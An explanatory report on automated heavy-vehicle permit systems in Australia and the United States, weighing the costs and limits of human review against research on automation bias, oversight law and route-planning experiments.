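### What agencies and hauliers expect to gain

The usual complaint about permits is delay. Permits in Australia can take weeks to approve, according to *Contemporary Heavy Vehicle Access Decision-Making for Road Managers*, a page from Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies. In Victoria, the wait could reach six months. The Victorian Transport Association, a hauliers' group quoted in the trade magazine Owner Driver, welcomed automation there partly because it would let operators plan with more certainty. A crane-hire firm can't promise to lift a roof on Monday if it doesn't know whether its crane will be allowed to drive to the site. Under the new national system, an operator can leave as soon as the software has produced a map, according to *New Era Of Auto PBS Approvals Nears*, a report by the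 industry association HVIA.

Agencies also want the same load to get the same answer. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads admits in its *Frequently asked questions* that its existing conditions and restrictions can be inconsistent across the state and hard for operators to find. It expects the new system to remove the need for a permit in about 80 percent of cases, leaving its engineers to assess the remaining applications individually.

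Fast answers may also change what hauliers put on the road. A firm that waits months for a decision will apply for the trailer it already has, but one that gets an answer in a minute can see which bridge is the obstacle and try an extra axle or a lighter load. The *June 2026 Statement* (2026) from Australia's Department of Infrastructure reports that Tasmanian operators have adapted vehicles and loads in this way. This would benefit both bridges and hauliers, provided that the trailer on the road matches the one in the application.

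Few people in this debate want to abolish permits, and Austroads expects that unusual journeys will still need them. "Routine" here means frequent, and frequent journeys can still be dangerous. In *What is the regime*, the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads estimates that the vehicles whose permits it is automating first make up less than 1 percent of heavy vehicle movements on its roads but pose the greatest risk to its bridges.

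### From bridge records to a map

The National Automated Access System (NAAS) grew out of Tasmania's Heavy Vehicle Access Management System. Tasmania introduced that system for oversized loads in 2016, according to the Department of State Growth's *Heavy Vehicle Access Management System (HVAMS) Approach and Attributes*.

The process begins with road data. Queensland records the largest dimensions that will fit on each road segment, and which vehicles can cross each bridge and on what conditions. Collecting this information is slow. The Department of Infrastructure's *May 2025 Statement* (2025) lists the dimensions and capacity of bridges, tunnels and intersections among the data that governments were still gathering for early releases. Queensland alone has more than 3,100 bridges on its network, and engineers designed about half of them for a three-axle truck of 33 tonnes or less.

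Each road manager then decides how much risk to accept. The strain a truck will put on a bridge is uncertain, because the truck may weigh more than its operator declared or cross off-centre. Engineers allow for this by multiplying the truck's effect by a load factor before comparing it with the bridge's spare strength.

Queensland uses different factors depending on how it assumes the vehicle will cross. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a bridge has 1,000 units of strength to spare, and a low loader (a trailer with a low deck for heavy machinery) uses 600. With a factor of 1.8, the low loader counts as 1,080 and may not cross. If the department requires the low loader to crawl along the centre line and trusts the driver to obey, it might accept a factor of 1.6. The low loader then counts as 960 and may cross. Somebody has to choose the factor before any operator uses the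 system.

The operator then enters the vehicle's details, including tyre size, on a public website that doesn't require an account. The software checks the vehicle against every Queensland road and bridge in its records and draws a map showing which are open, open with conditions, or closed to it. The conditions may include escort vehicles, curfews or a particular way of crossing a bridge. The operator picks a route from the map, whereas an American permit usually specifies one.

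If a bridge blocks the way, the operator can change the load or the trailer and get a new map. If there is still no workable route, the operator may apply for a permit.

A permit exempts one applicant from the size and weight limits, while a notice exempts a whole category of vehicles. The National Heavy Vehicle Regulator's *Australian Defence Force Class 1 and 3 Heavy Vehicle Exemption Notice 2026* (2026) makes the system-generated map the official statement of where a defence vehicle may go, and the conditions on the map are legally binding. The exemption covers only the vehicle that the operator described, so an operator who understates the weight has no exemption for the actual load.

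### Judgement moves from the case to the rule

Under the permit system, a council engineer might receive a request for one crane to cross one bridge. With NAAS, the engineer decides in advance what may cross the bridge and on what conditions, and may never hear about that crane. The Department of Infrastructure describes decision-making as "effectively pre-loaded". People still make the decisions, but about categories of vehicle and levels of risk, so the engineer's role changes from reviewing requests to supervising.

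These decisions can last for years. One manager at the regulator signed the defence notice, which runs from January 2026 to January 2031. The maps can change during that time because they depend on the current records, so an employee who edits a bridge's record can change where vehicles may legally drive, even though the job may look like data entry.

Queensland has commonly granted low loaders 12-month permits, so under the old system one examination could cover a year of trips. The department now intends to replace this blanket consent with permits whose length depends on the job. With automation, the vehicles that still need permits may get closer human attention than before.

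A rule made in advance can't account for events on the road on the day of travel unless somebody enters them. The Tasmanian Department of State Growth, in *Performance Based Standards (PBS) Level 2B and 3A Networks via NAAS*, tells operators to check for closures and road conditions before they travel. Carriers in Tasmania therefore still do part of the job that Washington gives them, though Tasmania has already compared the vehicle with the bridges.

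The rule also depends on drivers doing what the engineers assumed. In the Tasmanian system, an operator can use a slider to reduce the vehicle's mass on the screen, which may remove a restriction at a bridge, although moving the slider does not change the actual load. To address this problem, Queensland requires tracking devices that record position and speed, and on-board scales that weigh each group of axles. The department says that better information about actual loads lets it adjust the risk it accepts and offer more access.

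Low loaders could start using the Queensland system before they had this equipment. Their operators have until 30 June 2028 to enrol and fit working tracking devices, and certified scales do not yet exist for hydraulic suspensions. The department can use roadside scales and cameras in the meantime, and its engineers may have set cautious factors to allow for the gap. But for more than a year and a half, some of the assumptions behind the maps will be harder to check than they should be once the system is finished.

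### The rollout so far

In August 2022, Australian transport ministers agreed to cut permits by 50 percent within three years and by 90 percent within five. When the first three years ended, NAAS, the new national system, covered only defence vehicles. According to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Australian Defence Force (ADF) implementation* (2026), 66 types of these vehicles moved to NAAS on 26 May 2025, with 24 local governments and two port authorities taking part in Queensland.

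In October 2025, governments agreed on a three-year, A$40 million plan for the second phase. The June 2026 statement gives the following timetable, which the governments may still change. Performance-based trucks are those that regulators approve based on how they handle, even if they exceed the standard dimensions.

| Year | Main releases and aims |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Defence vehicles in Queensland and Tasmania; performance-based trucks in Tasmania |
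| 2026 | Low loaders in Queensland; an online portal for road managers |
| 2027 | Cranes and other special-purpose vehicles in Queensland; defence vehicles in South Australia, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory; a link to Victoria's system |
| 2028 | Oversized loads in South Australia; platform trailers and performance-based trucks in Queensland; special-purpose vehicles in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory; defence vehicles in Victoria and the Northern Territory |
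| 2029 | Real-time authorisation for many journeys |

Queensland's release date for low loaders moved several times. In May 2025, the plan was to release a system for oversized loads in the third quarter of that year. A later timetable from the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads gave September 2026 for low loaders, and HVIA's *TMR NAAS Preview Webinar + Updates* then gave 1 November. The department's *Implementation*, last updated on 30 November 2026, lists the system as available to eligible low loaders from 25 November, about three weeks later than planned. It does not report how many operators have used the system. A low loader arriving from another state may still need an ordinary permit for the part of its journey outside Queensland.

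The 90 percent target is due in August 2027, when several states and vehicle types will not yet be included. Governments now promise real-time decisions for "many" journeys by 2029, but the June statement gives no percentage.

### What the results measure

Tasmania has the clearest result. It extended its system to cranes in August 2019, according to *Cost benefit analysis of extending the Heavy Vehicle Access Management System* (2022), a study for the state by the consultancy HoustonKemp. Permit applications for special-purpose vehicles such as mobile cranes fell about 97 percent, from 669 in 2018–19, the last full year before the change, to fewer than 20 in 2021–22. The timing makes it very likely that the system caused the drop.

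However, cranes that travel under a map no longer need a permit, so applications would have fallen just as much even if half the maps had been wrong.

Victoria's Heavy Vehicle Structural Assessment Permit System went live in January 2026 and processed over 2,300 assessments in its first 60 days, compared with about 1,000 in the previous 12 months. At the new pace, it would complete about 14,000 in a year.

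This system does less than NAAS. It checks whether state bridges and culverts can carry a vehicle, and the operator still gets a permit instead of a map. The National Heavy Vehicle Regulator's *Heavy Vehicle Structural Assessment Permit System (HVSAPS)* explains that councils continue to use their existing process, and the state must still carry out other assessments, such as whether the vehicle fits the geometry of the road. The June statement describes turnaround falling to minutes, while Transport Victoria's *Automated permits bridge the gap for heavy vehicle operators* (2026) describes approval falling to days, probably because the first refers to the bridge calculation and the second to the whole decision.

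Along with changing its software, Victoria abolished its bridge assessment fees for everything except superloads, which it estimates saves operators up to A$20,000. Some hauliers may have applied because the fee was gone, and others may have delayed their applications until the launch. The count therefore reflects extra demand as well as faster processing.

The extra demand also complicates the claim that automation frees staff for difficult loads. Transport Victoria expects to automate up to 85 percent of structural assessments, which leaves at least 15 percent for engineers. If requests continued at 14,000 a year, engineers would have about 2,100 manual assessments, twice the entire earlier workload. The initial rush will probably fade, but engineers may not have less to do even if most assessments are automated.

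The Tasmanian and Victorian figures measure volume and speed. To show that the systems are safe, the states would also need to compare rates of bridge strikes, structural damage and wrongly approved vehicles before and after automation. The June statement does not include these rates. Elischer (2023), in *Heavy Vehicle Access Management System (HVAMS)*, set out to show that Tasmania's system improves the return on road investment in both safety and productivity. TASSIC's case study, *Heavy Vehicle Access Management System (HVAMS)*, lists less road damage among operators' reasons for using the system. In America, WSDOT expects the clearance tool linked to its new permit system to help reduce bridge strikes, but officials in Kansas and Iowa said automation had not reduced strikes much there.

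A small state would struggle to prove the point even with perfect records. If one permit in 10,000 led to a strike, Tasmania's 669 applications a year would produce one about every 15 years, which is too few to detect an improvement. Damage from excess weight is even harder to count, because a bridge can wear out over many crossings without any single one leaving a visible mark. Checking a sample of maps against the real bridges would give an answer much sooner than waiting for accidents.

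### What it would cost to look at every permit

The obvious alternative is to have a person examine each application. Washington's figures give an idea of the cost. Carriers issued themselves 156,564 of the state's 183,502 permits in 2023. Assume that a reviewer needs ten minutes for each of these and works 1,700 hours a year. The total is then

156,564 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 26,000 hours, or about 15 full-time staff.

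The ten minutes is a guess, and the number of people needed depends heavily on it. Five people could give each permit a three-minute glance, but spending half an hour on each with the bridge records would take 46.

People who want more review can argue that 15 reviewers would be cheap. If each costs $100,000 a year, which is also an assumption, together they would cost about $1.5 million a year, or $10 a permit, which the state could add to the fee. The new Skagit span cost about $8.5 million, so the reviewers would cover their cost if they prevented one such collapse every five or six years.

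Washington's permit staff also used to do much more of this work, receiving applications by fax, checking them, and contacting customers about corrections. Staff issued 58,824 permits in 2014, or 36 percent of the total, but only 6 percent in 2019. WSDOT attributes the change to financial security rules that took effect in 2015 and stopped staff from issuing most permits by fax or email, so the decline is not evidence that the checks were useless.

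Supporters of automation can use the same 26,000 hours to argue that review is a poor way to spend money. The NTSB's count of high-load strikes on Washington's bridges averages about 17 a year. Even if every strike involved a carrier with a self-issued permit, which is unlikely, that would be about one strike for every 9,200 permits at 2023 volumes. A reviewer spending ten minutes on each application would get through 10,200 a year, of which roughly one would end in a strike. This calculation mixes older strikes with newer permits, and the strike records were probably incomplete. But even with three times as many strikes, a reviewer would have to pick out about three applications from ten thousand.

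On this view, $1.5 million would be better spent on measuring clearances by lane, since one good measurement improves every later decision about that bridge. Using reviewers would also bring back delays. Washington would need to process more than 600 of these applications each working day, and a carrier who applied on Friday evening might wait until Monday.

The state could check one in twenty permits instead of all or none. This would take about 1,300 hours a year, less than one full-time job. The checks would stop few bad permits, but they could help the state estimate how many it was issuing.

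### One wrong entry, many permits

The main objection to automation is that software repeats its mistakes. An officer who misreads a clearance issues one bad permit, but a wrong clearance in the database affects every load that depends on it, perhaps for years. Supporters reply that an authority can fix every later decision by correcting the record once, while the separate mistakes of 15 reviewers have no single correction.

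Which of these matters more depends on how long the error lasts. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve one application in a thousand. At Washington's volume, that makes about 157 bad permits a year. Now suppose software makes no such mistakes, but one wrong clearance figure causes it to wrongly approve one application in a hundred. It would issue about four bad permits a day and reach 157 in a little over five weeks. If staff find the error before then, the software will have issued fewer bad permits than reviewers would in a year, but if nobody finds it for a year, it will have issued ten times as many.

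This comparison overstates how well the reviewers would do, because they would use the same database as the automated system. They might notice an implausible clearance, but even a careful reviewer will often make the wrong decision when the record is inaccurate.

Queensland's old rules show that manual permitting can also repeat the same error across many permits. The state set up its approach to these vehicles in 1987, using tables of permitted weights based on engineering from the 1970s. Trailers have since changed, and some now cross bridges in an ordinary lane, although the engineers expected them to use the centre. The department's research found that its approach had allowed some vehicles to exceed the assessed capacity of bridges they crossed. People processed applications throughout this period, but even a careful reviewer will approve too heavy a load if the table allows it. Engineers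 found the problem only when they examined the rules and the bridges together.

The new system makes that kind of investigation easier. An authority that keeps its past applications can rerun them after changing a rule and list every vehicle that gets a different answer, which would be a huge job with paper files. But the engineers who choose the new load factors can also make mistakes, and a wrong factor would affect far more crossings than a mistake about one bridge.

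A correction also has to reach operators who already have a map. A public website without user accounts has no obvious list of people to warn, although the authority might be able to trace some operators through their tracking devices. The others get the correction only when they generate the map again, so a driver may still be using Monday's map on Thursday.

The authority has to hear about an error before it can correct it. Queensland's road managers can submit changes through a web form, or by email if they are urgent. Hauliers can help, but they have much more reason to report a bridge that the system wrongly closes than one it wrongly opens. A wrongly closed bridge loses them time and money, so they will probably complain, whereas a wrongly opened one gives them a shorter trip and they may never know that anything was wrong. An authority that relies on complaints will therefore tend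 to correct the rules that are too strict and leave the ones that are too lax.

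## The case that human review is often nominal

Sceptics doubt that an official's approval would be worth much even if Washington hired enough reviewers to examine every permit application. They argue that even conscientious reviewers are bad at checking a computer's decisions, so an authority that gives them this job may get only the appearance of a safeguard. Carriers and bridge engineers who believe in the safeguard may then take less care themselves.

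The best-known arguments for this view come from research on process plants, courts, police forces and a nuclear accident. They apply to a permit reviewer only by analogy, and some of the analogies are closer than others.

### The work that automation leaves over

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In a permit office, these tasks are the cases the software could not settle, which have little else in common.

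Automating the routine permits also leaves officers less prepared for the difficult ones. An officer who planned ordinary routes all week with a paper map learned the roads that way. Bainbridge argued that people build such knowledge only by using it and finding out whether they were right. She worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. An office that automated 15 years ago may now employ reviewers who have never planned a route by hand. They may also get little feedback. In Washington, the bridge office did not tell the permit office about bridge strikes, so an officer who approved a bad route might never have found out.

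Bainbridge's most serious objection is that people are asked to check a system that was installed because it does the job better than they can. Permit software compares loads with roads faster and more accurately than staff can, yet authorities ask staff to confirm its results. A reviewer with ten minutes to check a route that crosses 200 bridges has three seconds per bridge, which is far too short to redo a load rating. The reviewer can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A conscientious reviewer might plan the whole route again, but that removes the point of having the software. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

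She also reported that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. This applies only loosely to permit work, since a reviewer opens one application after another and has to act on each. Her remark about logbooks applies more closely. Plant managers made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy a number without noticing what it is. A permit form that made the reviewer type in the lowest clearance on the route would have the same weakness.

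Much of Bainbridge's paper is about operators who have to take over a failing process within seconds or minutes. A permit office can hold an application until the next day, and the only consequence is delay. Bainbridge recommended stopping automatically where stopping is simple and cheap, which here would mean that the software refuses any route with a missing clearance until somebody measures it. The task she called "impossible" is mainly checking whether the computer followed its rules. A reviewer who knows about last week's roadworks can still check the computer's data.

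### Reviewers as a reason to trust the software

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised the discretion of staff, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his criticism covers reviewers but does not extend to supervisors who test the system as a whole.

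He found that most of the evidence was against the policies. Police officers in London treated matches from a facial recognition system as correct about three times as often as they were. American judges overrode scores predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, but often to detain people whom the tool had recommended releasing. Explanations did not reliably help, and in some studies they made people trust a wrong recommendation more. A permit reviewer who sees "all structures pass" printed beside a route may react the same way.

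The evidence on judges probably makes permit reviewers look worse than they are. A permit reviewer can telephone a maintenance depot and ask how high a bridge is, but nobody at a bail hearing can check whether the defendant will commit a crime next year.

Green's other criticism, which applies more directly to permits, is that a promise of human oversight makes people accept software they would otherwise reject. A legislature might tolerate doubtful clearance data because it has heard that staff review the difficult loads. Green thinks an agency that trusts its software only with frequent overrides should improve the software or stop using it. If reviewers keep changing routes because the clearance data is out of date, the agency should remeasure the bridges. He would also require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt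 the software.

He also sees a contradiction in the policies. Governments buy algorithms to apply the same rules to everybody, then add people to make exceptions. An auto-issue limit partly avoids this because it keeps decisions on routine loads consistent and reserves discretion for large ones. The contradiction returns if the authority expects reviewers to use judgement on large loads but also criticises them for deciding similar cases differently.

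### Who takes the blame

A reviewer with little real control can still be useful to the authority as someone to blame after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technical system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

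One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level the operators needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The plant's managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. News coverage concentrated on human error, and one Associated Press report mentioned the design of the control room only at the end. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the coverage hid the role of the people who had put them in that position.

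Suppose a reviewer approves a load 15 feet 2 inches high to pass under a bridge with a recorded clearance of 15 feet 6 inches. After that clearance was recorded, a contractor added three inches of asphalt to the road under the bridge and told nobody, so the load has only an inch to spare. The trailer bounces and the load hits the bridge. The reviewer's name is on the permit, but an investigator would have to look harder to find the contractor, the manager who never arranged for contractors to report resurfacing, and the official who allowed reviewers ten minutes per case.

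Green describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

A reviewer without real choices may not feel responsible for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash if they had no meaningful choice. A permit officer who can only click "approve" could therefore feel little responsibility for a decision that the public will blame them for.

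### What would show that review is real

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions that a person must meet to be effective: "causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and fitting intentions". In a permit office, these mean power to change the outcome, knowledge of the case and the system, time and attention, and motives that suit the job. How much of each a person needs depends on the setting. A job description can list all four even if the reviewer lacks them, so the evidence has to come from what the office does.

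A permit office can fairly easily test whether its reviewers know enough to judge a route. For a tall load, a reviewer needs to know the clearance over each lane, when somebody last measured it, and which bridges the software assumed to be strong enough without rating them. The office could take 50 recently approved permits, ask the reviewers which structure on each route had the smallest margin, and check which records they opened. If permit staff have no access to the bridge files, the office can conclude without a test that they lack this knowledge.

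Refusals and altered routes suggest that reviewers have power only if those decisions stood, so the office should check what happened afterwards. A manager may have reversed most refusals after the carrier called. Or the carrier may have reapplied with a height just under the auto-issue limit, received a permit within a minute and moved the same load.

Timestamps give some evidence of attention. If reviewers approve cases faster as the queue grows, and almost stop refusing them, they are probably skimming. Long review times prove less than short ones, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people supervising AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks and repeatedly asks for permission) eventually stop looking closely at what they approve. Permit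 software is much simpler, but a reviewer with a long queue of sound routes also has to click "approve" again and again. A seeded case, which is a test application with a known fault placed among real ones, gives more direct evidence of attention than timestamps do.

Reviewers' motives depend heavily on what the permit office rewards. If it measures staff on turnaround and requires a written justification for refusals but not for approvals, it rewards approval. Appraisals that credit justified refusals would be better evidence of sound motives, as would a refusal rate that does not dip just before the office reports its turnaround times. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating work could encourage the right intentions, although designers can't rule out people with conflicting interests.

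### Failing to look and deferring anyway

Suppose the permit file does contain an email about the asphalt, and the reviewer approves the route anyway. The permit looks the same whether the reviewer never opened the email or read it and trusted the software instead.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two failures. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the person follows the system despite having seen the evidence.

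Jovchevski and colleagues associate the weak form with negligence. The reviewer had a duty to look, could have looked, and exposed other people to a risk by not doing so. In the strong form, the reviewer does look, but treats the software's judgement as better than their own because it comes from the software. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this as a failure of the duty to exercise human judgement, though they think deference can be reasonable where a system reliably outperforms people on a task that people cannot check for themselves.

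If a permit reviewer knows that the clearance table lags behind resurfacing work, the software's general accuracy is a poor reason to trust it about a bridge with new asphalt. Jovchevski and colleagues give a similar example in reply to the objection that a reviewer with little confidence in their own view may be right to trust the software. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system has too little data on applicants like the one in front of him, but accepts its score because it is usually accurate.

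Their evidence that the strong form exists includes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, both with and without AI advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with advice, the expert adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change made the estimate worse in 38 cases and better in 29. In this sample, deference therefore did harm only somewhat more often than it helped, and a rule against ever deferring would also have prevented the 29 improvements.

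Neither label fits a reviewer who had no fair chance to find the problem. The labels apply only if a person with suitable expertise could have obtained and recognised the evidence with reasonable effort, and Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. If the email about the asphalt went to another department, or the reviewer had 200 cases that day, whoever organised the work is mainly to blame.

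Institutions can also lead people to defer to software they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought risk-assessment tools were not particularly reliable but preferred to use them because they reduced the professional risk of a decision. A permit officer may reason similarly, since the system's approval is easier to defend than a hunch about the road surface. Retraining that officer would not help much while the incentive remains.

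### What European and British law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirements, people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to remain alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act makes the provider, the firm that supplies the system, responsible for enabling this awareness. They expect the requirement to be hard to enforce, and propose that technical standards under the Act refer to research on automation bias. An on-screen warning might make reviewers aware of the bias without making them better at catching bad routes. The road authority, which the Act calls the deployer, decides how many cases each reviewer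 gets. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which partly overlaps with the four conditions.

The Act probably does not cover most permit software, which compares numbers with tables and searches a map. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A vendor could not be certain that its software was excluded, because the Act does include some methods based on logic and encoded knowledge. The definition would much more clearly cover a model that learned from past permits which applications to approve.

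If permit software counts as AI, it must also be high-risk. The 2024 text of the Act lists safety components used in managing and operating road traffic as high-risk, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since narrowed the definition of "safety component". The provider determines the system's intended purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for automation, convenience or efficient service do not qualify.

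Software that keeps tall loads away from low bridges seems to have a safety purpose, although lawyers could dispute whether issuing a permit is part of managing traffic. Software that only sorts applications into queues has no safety purpose. The definition gives vendors a reason to describe their product as a time-saver, but the word "solely" should limit this if the same product rejects routes because of clearances. The regulation also mentions tools that assess applications for public permits as an example of AI outside the high-risk category. That passage is about bias against groups of applicants, so it does not settle whether a tool that checks bridges is high-risk.

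The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The later date would normally apply to a permit system. The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded as a safety component in products under EU sectoral safety law. Until the duties apply, a European road authority with high-risk permit software would have no duty under Article 14. A weaker general duty, which also covers other AI systems, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The earlier version required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

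British data protection law protects people against significant decisions that a computer makes alone, so an organisation might add a token human to avoid those protections. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, ruled this out in 2020 guidance that Green quotes. It said that human input must be "meaningful" and that a decision remains automated if somebody has merely "rubberstamped" it. Parliament has since included this idea in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement.

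This test covers few permit applicants, because it protects individuals and most applicants are companies, though an owner-driver might qualify. It has an advantage over the European rule because it applies whether or not the software is AI, so even a plain table of clearances could be enough to trigger it.

How often a reviewer agrees with the software would be a poor test of rubber-stamping in a permit office, though guidance that Green surveyed treats almost constant agreement as a sign of it. Suppose the software is wrong about one referred application in 500. Over 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would disagree with it twice, and a reviewer who approved everything unread would never disagree. Their agreement rates would be 99.8 and 100 percent, too close for a regulator to tell which of them had read the applications.

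### What an imperfect reviewer is still worth

Human review can be defended even if reviewers miss some errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors. He considers whether human review can be improved further an open research question, and he does not want governments to respond to his criticisms by letting algorithms decide alone.

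A reviewer who catches only some errors still helps, provided that other people keep checking. Suppose that software approves 100 bad routes and carriers catch half of them, so 50 reach the road. If a reviewer catches 30 beforehand and carriers still catch half of the remaining 70, only 35 reach the road. But if official approval makes carriers less careful and they catch only a quarter of the 70, about 53 reach the road, slightly more than with no reviewer. In this example, the reviewer does more harm than good if carriers catch less than about 29 percent of the bad routes that remain.

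These figures are invented, and the effect on carriers could be the opposite. If the NTSB was right about carriers' motives in the Skagit case, a reviewer would make them more careful.

A reviewer also gives carriers someone to argue with. If the software refuses a load because a clearance is out of date, the carrier can send a photograph of the new bridge and ask a person to look again. Green objects that a right to human intervention after a decision puts the burden on people who may lack the knowledge or money to use it. That is less of a problem for a haulage company, which will notice a refusal and has a contract at stake. It is a much bigger problem for the people driving over the bridge, who don't know that the authority has approved a permit and can't contest it before the load arrives.

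The remaining argument is accountability. A named official can explain why they approved a route, whereas a carrier that questions the software may get only a list of rules. But the official can only do this if they had a reason for the approval. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) proposes that every consequential decision should include a condition, testable by someone else, under which it would have gone the other way. He developed the idea for software agents and illustrates it mostly with his own projects, so its value in a permit office is untested.

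This would take little effort to try. For the load 15 feet 2 inches high, with a 4-inch buffer, a reviewer could write: "Left lane only. Lowest clearance 15 feet 8 inches, measured in March. Refuse if below 15 feet 6 inches." A bridge engineer who knew that three inches of asphalt had since been added could tell from this note that the approval no longer held. If the file contained only a signature, the engineer would have to start the review again.

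## Whether supervisors catch bad automated routes

Experiments on route planning are closer to permit review than evidence from courts and nuclear plants. Participants had a map, a computer-generated route, and enough information to tell whether the route was bad. They judged one route at a time, as a permit reviewer would. But they were airline pilots, students, soldiers, army cadets and people recruited online, not permit reviewers. The results can suggest what kinds of mistakes permit staff might make, but can't be used to estimate how often they would make them.

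A person checking a route can accept a bad one, which is an error of commission, or reject a good one. An experiment has to count both errors, because a reviewer who rejected every route would never accept a bad one.

### Thirty pilots and a bad suggestion

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used two screens showing a map, the planned route, and the current and forecast weather to decide what an aircraft already in the air should do about storms ahead.

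The pilots used one of three versions of the planning tool, with ten pilots assigned at random to each:

- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Suggestion on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
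- **Automatic suggestion.** The pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case.

Everyone worked through the same four cases in the same order. The bad suggestion came in the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with thunderstorms scattered along the way, some too tall to fly over. The computer's first choice was a route to the east that ran between two severe storms that might merge, and very close to the forecast position of another. The program chose this route because it treated the forecast as fact. A pilot who knew how fast summer storms in Texas can change had good reason to avoid it, and a route to the west was more reasonable. Layton and colleagues picked this case, which used real weather data, because the suggestion was poor.

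| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out more than one kind of route in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

More pilots chose the poor route as the computer's involvement increased, but the groups are too small to rule out chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.30 for 1 in 10 against 4 in 10, meaning a gap at least this big would turn up about 30 percent of the time if the version made no difference. Pooling everyone who could get a suggestion (7 of 20) lowers the p-value only to about 0.21. A study would need roughly 30 to 40 pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

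One pilot in ten chose the poor route with no suggestion from the computer, so Layton and colleagues claim too much when they conclude that a system's design can "induce" 40 percent of pilots to select a poor plan.

More surprisingly, the other column of the table shows that the pilots who got the suggestion automatically were the most likely to work out alternatives, a statistically significant difference. They were not approving the computer's route blindly, but four of them still ended up with it.

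Several of these pilots made the same mistake. They noticed the suggested eastern route, worked out a western one, and rejected the western one only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They saw no other option, so they went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

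A permit reviewer could easily examine an alternative more closely than the software's route. Say the software proposes an Interstate route, and the reviewer finds an alternative on state highways. The alternative has a tight turn at one junction, so the reviewer rejects it and approves the Interstate route without checking it as carefully. But that route goes under an overpass with four inches to spare, and nobody has measured the clearance since the last resurfacing.

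This is also a problem for offices that judge reviewers by how long they spend on a case or how many records they open. The pilots with the automatic suggestion would have looked careful by that standard.

### What drawing the route changes

The first case gives firmer evidence that a suggestion changes the route people choose. On a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, all 30 pilots decided to pass north of a line of storms. Of the 20 who could get a suggestion, 18 took the computer's route. Only two of the other ten, who sketched their own routes, chose the same one. Six of the ten stayed farther north, which left more room in case the storms moved. Layton and colleagues put the probability of this difference arising by chance at less than 0.4 percent.

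They explain the difference by how the pilots had to work. At one navigation point, a pilot sketching a route had to choose between staying north and turning towards the destination. He zoomed in to decide, and saw how closely the shorter leg passed the forecast storm. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished line on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine.

In this case all the routes were reasonable, and the pilots who sketched routes were only more cautious. But a quick look at a finished route would also miss a serious fault. The experimenters themselves had predicted in general terms that pilots given an automatic suggestion would think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not realise that this would affect the first case.

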